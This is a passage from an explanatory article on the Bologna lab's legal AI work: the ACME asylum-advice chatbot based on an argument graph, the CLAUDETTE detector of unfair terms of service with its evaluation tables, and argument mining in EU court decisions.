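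Mancini and colleagues think that the methods for combining text and audio were too simple. Most teams processed the two separately and joined the results only at the end, so their programs could not learn, for instance, that a harsh tone matters more with some words than with others. The labels may matter just as much, because the annotators worked only from the text and could not mark a sentence that was fallacious only because of how a politician said it. They often disagreed even about the text. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.48 for detection and 0.50 for classification, and only 0.22 for false causes.

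These results don't contradict the 2016 study, which dealt with claims, not fallacies. The text program in that study mainly counted words and short phrases, so audio had more to add. With the stronger text models of 2025, nobody in the competition showed a clear benefit from adding audio.

### ACME: advice from an argument graph

While this work continued, Torroni returned to explicit reasoning. With Galassi and Bettina Fazzinga of the University of Calabria, he designed a chatbot that chooses its answers from a graph of arguments. They illustrated the idea in 2021 with questions about COVID-19 vaccines and developed it in *A privacy-preserving dialogue system based on argumentation* (2022), with an emphasis on data protection.

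*A Chatbot for Asylum-Seeking Migrants in Europe* (2024) applies this approach to asylum law. The chatbot, ACME, tries to identify the highest level of protection a migrant can apply for. In its graph, facts about the applicant support or attack possible conclusions about protection. ACME matches what the user writes to the facts in the graph and asks for more information when the answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned.

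In a simplified example, a chatbot advises a woman seeking protection under EU law. Refugee status is for people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. Subsidiary protection is for those who don't qualify as refugees but would face serious harm at home, such as torture or indiscriminate violence in a war. The woman writes that she fled fighting in her city. This supports subsidiary protection, but she might also qualify for refugee status, so the chatbot asks whether anyone persecuted her for her religion or opinions. If she says that soldiers threatened her because of her religion, her answer supports refugee status, and the chatbot recommends this higher form of protection. If she answers no, subsidiary protection remains. A fact that excludes her from protection, such as having committed a war crime, would attack both conclusions.

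A large language model could hold a more natural conversation, but it might invent a legal rule or give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. ACME uses language processing to interpret the user's words and a graph to determine the advice, so it can show which facts led to a recommendation and which would have changed it. A lawyer can also correct a mistake in the graph. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, which makes invented rules less of a worry but does less to weaken the case for advice that a lawyer can trace.

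The graph doesn't prevent every error. Fazzinga and colleagues noted that their earlier chatbot became unreliable if its language model misinterpreted the user's message or if the user gave conflicting information. Both could easily happen with asylum seekers, who may be writing in a second language about traumatic events. The graph also needs updating whenever the law changes.

*A Chatbot for Asylum-Seeking Migrants in Europe* presents ACME as a way to reduce the load on the commissions, courts and humanitarian organizations that deal with asylum applications. ACME could do this only if real applicants understood its questions, answered them accurately and trusted the result.

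## CLAUDETTE and the analysis of legal texts

CLAUDETTE finds unfair clauses in the terms of service of websites and apps, which few consumers read and no consumer can negotiate. Lawyers marked unfair clauses in real contracts, and a program learned from these examples to find similar clauses in new ones. ACME, by contrast, gives advice from a graph that people built by hand.

Lawyers and computer scientists built CLAUDETTE. Giovanni Sartor, who had earlier helped Torroni's group express norms in SCIFF, has posts at Bologna and at the European University Institute (EUI), which funded the work. The other legal scholars on the main paper were Giuseppe Contissa of Bologna, and Francesca Lagioia, Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and Przemyslaw Palka of the EUI. Lippi and Torroni were the computer scientists. Torroni's lab says on the University of Bologna's *Projects* page that it provided expertise in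 language technology and developed the detection tool. Lippi, who had moved to the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, is the paper's first author, and it is unclear how he and Torroni divided the technical work.

### What counts as unfair

Under EU Directive 93/13, a contract term is unfair if the consumer had no chance to negotiate it and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the two sides' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex gives examples, and the EU Court of Justice has ruled on others. A consumer can challenge a term in court, but few do. Consumer organizations and agencies can therefore bring their own proceedings against a company's terms.

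Somebody preparing such a case has to choose the contracts, search them for suspicious clauses, assess those clauses legally and draft the case file. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018), in *CLAUDETTE*, set out to automate only the search. Their paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2019 and extended a 2017 study of 20 contracts to 50, including those of Facebook, Netflix and Uber. The lawyers looked for eight kinds of clause:

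| Clause | What it does | Unfair examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Limits the company's duty to pay damages | 296 |
| Unilateral termination | Lets the company suspend or end the service | 236 |
| Unilateral change | Lets the company alter the service or contract | 188 |
| Content removal | Lets the company delete the user's content | 118 |
| Contract by using | Binds people simply because they use the service | 117 |
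| Choice of law | Decides which country's law applies | 70 |
| Jurisdiction | Decides which courts hear disputes | 68 |
| Arbitration | Sends disputes to an arbitrator | 44 |

The lawyers graded each clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. For example, Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco County, which they graded as clearly unfair because consumers elsewhere would have to sue far from home. The next paragraph of the terms exempted people whose local law lets them sue at home, and the lawyers graded that as clearly fair.

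For training, the team combined the two grades of unfairness into one positive class, which contained 1,032 of the 12,011 sentences, or 8.6%. The share ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's contract to 16.2% in TrueCaller's.

### From a sentence to a label

Twitter's terms stated that "the Services may change from time to time, at our discretion". The lawyers marked this as a potentially unfair unilateral change clause. They gave every clause of this kind the same grade, because the annex to the directive suggests that such clauses are unfair but the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on one.

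When a user pastes this text into the CLAUDETTE website, the program first splits it into sentences. It then represents each sentence by its words, its pairs of neighboring words and their parts of speech, giving rarer items more weight. Eight support vector machines, one for each kind of clause, score the result:

f(x) = w · x + b

Here x contains the values for the sentence's words and phrases, w contains the weights that the program learned for them, and b is a constant. Word pairs such as "sole discretion" and "any time" were among the strongest signs of an unfair clause. The program flags the sentence if any of the eight scores is positive. A second set of classifiers, trained only on unfair clauses, then picks the most likely category. The user sees the Twitter sentence in bold and can point to it to see the label "unilateral change". Twitter's contract was part of the corpus, so this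 example shows how the program works but not how accurate it is.

To measure accuracy, Lippi and colleagues held back one contract at a time, trained each program on the others and averaged the scores over all 50. They left out fragments of fewer than five words.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
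| Tree kernels | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Eight word-based classifiers | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Vote among five programs | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |

The vote, which flagged a sentence if at least three programs did, scored best. The website used the eight word-based classifiers because they were much more efficient. Tree kernels, which Lippi and Torroni had used to find claims by sentence structure, did worse than simple words and phrases, probably because companies tend to reserve their rights in much the same words. The neural network may have done worse because 50 contracts gave it too little to learn from.

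Because the program processes one sentence at a time, it can flag the San Francisco rule in the Dropbox example without taking account of the exception that follows. The team also tried programs that labeled the sentences of a contract as a sequence, but these scored slightly lower on average.

Other researchers have reused the data. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) made it a benchmark for legal language models and rated the task "moderately difficult". *Text to Trust* (2025), a study of ways to fine-tune language models for the same task, also cites the dataset. *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023) cites CLAUDETTE as notable earlier work but deals with commercial contracts.

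### Adding a legal reason

CLAUDETTE could flag a termination clause but not explain what was wrong with it. A high confidence score is little help to a consumer or lawyer, who needs a reason such as "the clause does not state the grounds for termination". Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues first tried to provide such reasons in *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (2019), using a memory network, a neural network that can look things up in a stored list.

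Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, including Lippi and Torroni, developed the idea in *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (2021). They doubled the corpus to 100 contracts and concentrated on the five hardest kinds of clause. The legal experts wrote nearly 80 reasons, or rationales, ranging from seven for unilateral changes to 28 for unilateral termination, and linked each unfair clause to the rationales that applied. For example, Academia.edu reserved the right to terminate its terms "at any time and without prior notice". The experts linked this clause to two rationales, the lack of stated grounds and the lack of required notice.

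The network compares a clause q with every stored rationale mᵢ:

wᵢ = σ(s(q, mᵢ))

c = Σ wᵢ mᵢ

The function s measures how well the clause and the rationale match, and σ turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1. Because each rationale gets its own weight, the network can select several or none. It combines the selected rationales into c, adds c to its representation of the clause, and classifies the clause as fair or unfair. The rationales with high weights serve as the explanation. In the best version, training also penalized the network unless the experts' rationales outscored the others by a set margin.

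The first two columns of figures below are F1 scores for detecting each kind of clause. The others show how often the network returned a rationale for an unfair clause, how often its top-ranked rationale was correct when it did, and how often always picking the most common rationale would be correct.

| Clause | Word-based program | Memory network | Rationale offered | First choice right | Most common right |
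|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.526 | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| Unilateral change | 0.673 | 0.665 | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.606 | 15% | 38% | 55% |
| Limitation of liability | 0.636 | 0.659 | 17% | 32% | 68% |
| Unilateral termination | 0.636 | 0.666 | 100% | 39% | 39% |

These F1 scores are lower than the original CLAUDETTE's, partly because the program had to detect each kind of clause separately. The memory helped a lot with arbitration clauses and slightly with three other kinds.

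The network's explanations are less impressive. Ruggeri and colleagues emphasize that when it selected any rationales, a correct one was among them in 63% to 91% of cases. But for content removal and liability clauses, it usually selected none. It offered a rationale for 55% of the unfair arbitration clauses, and its first choice was right for 74% of those, or about 41% of all unfair arbitration clauses. Always naming the most common rationale would have been right for 70%. As a share of all unfair clauses of each kind, the network's correct first choices didn't beat that rule for any of the five kinds.

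### The case for AI on the consumer's side

The CLAUDETTE team also made a political argument for this kind of tool. *Towards Consumer-Empowering Artificial Intelligence* (Contissa, Lagioia and colleagues, 2018) gave an early version of it. The same seven researchers, Torroni among them, later published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

*Consumer Protection Requires Artificial Intelligence* (Lippi, Contissa and colleagues, 2019) argues that regulation is "necessary, but insufficient". Consumers already have many rights but lack the time, knowledge and money to use them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the main check on economic power is an opposing power. Since companies now use AI to profile and influence their customers, the team concludes that consumers and their organizations need AI too. It could check contracts and privacy policies, detect discriminatory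 pricing or show when an app leaks data. Companies have little financial reason to build such tools, so governments and foundations should pay for the early work.

The strength of this argument depends on why unfair terms survive. A program that finds them quickly is valuable if nobody has time to look for them, but a longer list will change little if agencies already know about plenty of unfair terms and lack the staff or the will to act. The team gave a fuller account in *The Force Awakens* (Lippi, Contissa and colleagues, 2020), which Agnieszka Jablonowska joined as an eighth author. The paper suggests that agencies may lack the resources to analyze all these contracts, and notes that they have rarely joined forces against a big platform, as they did with Airbnb.

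The tools also make errors. An average contract in the first corpus had about 21 unfair sentences. With its average scores, the best program would find about 17 of them, miss four and wrongly flag three or four others. That is a good result for an agency that would otherwise not read the contract, but a lawyer who must find every unfair term would still have to read the whole document. The 2020 article also describes a possible app that could automatically send its findings to the authorities. At the website's precision of about 0.81, nearly one flag in five would be false, and understaffed agencies would have to sort through the flags. Lippi and colleagues say that such tools would not replace lawyers, who would concentrate on assessing what the software had found.

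Four legal experts collected and analyzed the contracts for the 100-contract corpus over eighteen months. The team acknowledges that expert annotation is expensive and suggests crowdsourcing, sharing data with consumer organizations and learning from unlabeled text, though it accepts that the quality of crowdsourced labels is still disputed. It also wants programs to use legal knowledge directly, to improve detection and explain the results. The memory network was one attempt at this, and its results show that it is difficult.

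Even a correct flag is only a prediction of what the project's lawyers would say. A court may disagree with them or decide that the answer depends on the circumstances. A right to close accounts might be acceptable for a free news site but unfair if customers lose films they have bought. The CLAUDETTE paper says "potentially unfair" for this reason. The 2020 article is less careful, saying the team's study indicates that all big online platforms use unfair terms. The lawyers did find suspicious clauses in every contract in the study, and some closely resemble terms that courts have already rejected, but no court ruled on the corpus as a whole.

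### Arguments in court decisions

Torroni and Sartor have also applied argument mining to judgments. In *Detecting Arguments in CJEU Decisions on Fiscal State Aid* (2022), Grundler, Santin and colleagues presented Demosthenes, a collection of 40 EU Court of Justice decisions on whether a tax measure gives some companies an unlawful advantage. The paper's ten authors included Torroni, Sartor, Lagioia, Galassi and Ruggeri.

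The annotations have three levels, which identify the parts of an argument, classify them by type and record the scheme, or pattern of reasoning. For example, a court might say that a tax break is available only to shipping companies, cite an earlier judgment on similar measures and conclude that the tax break is selective. The first statement is a factual premise, the second a legal premise that relies on precedent, and the last a conclusion. The team tested programs on four classification tasks based on these labels.

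In *Argumentation Structure Prediction in CJEU Decisions on Fiscal State Aid*, Santin, Grundler and colleagues (2023) went beyond labeling premises and conclusions to the harder problem of predicting which premise supports which conclusion. They hoped this could help reveal the reasons behind a judgment, or even inconsistencies in it, but noted that the reasoning is complex and that few datasets exist.

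People find these links difficult too. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), two law students with backgrounds in tax and corporate law independently annotated American tax cases. Their agreement (kappa) on direct links was only 0.02 to 0.12 under strict matching and 0.36 under looser matching. It was about 0.59 on whether one statement supported another through any chain of steps. The cases and annotation rules differ from those of Demosthenes, but the result suggests that a link counted as a program's error may sometimes be a reasonable reading of the judgment.

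### Privacy, tax and language models

The newer projects extend both lines of work. PRIMA deals with privacy policies and includes a prototype for assessing whether they are lawful. Privacy policies are harder to assess than terms of service, partly because a policy can break the law by leaving something out, which can't be detected from any single sentence. PRIMA held its final conference in January 2026, according to the Language Technologies Lab (2026). POLINE is building a tool to find and analyze legal principles in decisions on value-added tax by the EU Court of Justice and the supreme courts of Italy, Sweden and Bulgaria.

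The lab now focuses on using LLMs to detect unfair clauses, but remains open to other methods. It has also returned to how experts label data. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) proposed that annotators record which guideline applies to a text instead of choosing the final label. A table then converts the guideline into a label. For an arbitration clause, a lawyer would record that the hearing takes place outside the consumer's country, and the table would convert this to "unfair". If a court later decided that this reason was not enough to make a clause unfair, the researchers could change the table without asking lawyers to reread every contract.

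In a test on news sentences, this took annotators about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labeling. But it revealed disagreements that ordinary labels don't show. In 66 of the 115 cases where two annotators chose different guidelines, they still arrived at the same label.

Ruggeri and colleagues also used the 100 CLAUDETTE contracts, whose rationales could serve as guidelines. LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal texts, did significantly better on arbitration and liability clauses when it learned to match clauses to the text of the rationales, but the difference was not significant for the other three kinds. Three small LLMs, given instructions but no training examples, scored between 0.55 and 0.64 on the same clauses, while LegalBERT with ordinary labels scored between 0.72 and 0.88. The LLMs did much worse when they had to choose the rationale first. They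 were 2024 versions of Mistral, Llama and Phi with at most about eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models. These figures come from the preprint of the paper, which *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a leading NLP journal, accepted in 2026.

### Torroni's public statements on AI

Torroni gave a talk to archivists as part of a series on archives and responsible AI. The slides, titled *L'uso dell'Intelligenza Artificiale nella classificazione automatica di testi*, are undated, but they list DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, so the talk probably took place in 2025 or later.

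He told the archivists that they don't necessarily need an LLM to classify documents. An LLM needs good descriptions of the categories, while a smaller program trained for the task needs a carefully prepared set of examples. His example was ALMA GAIE, which sorts the University of Bologna's research and teaching by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

He described LLMs as versatile, easy to use and good at understanding context. He also warned that they can make up convincing falsehoods and that small changes to a prompt can affect their answers. Cloud services raise problems of privacy and dependence on a supplier, while a local system is expensive to develop.

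Torroni concluded that no classifier is perfect and that rigorous evaluation is crucial. Such evaluation requires documents labeled by subject experts, preferably with at least two of them checking each label. In the 2019 commentary, Torroni and his co-authors argued that regulation alone cannot protect consumers, though the slides do not cover regulation or the wider risks of AI.
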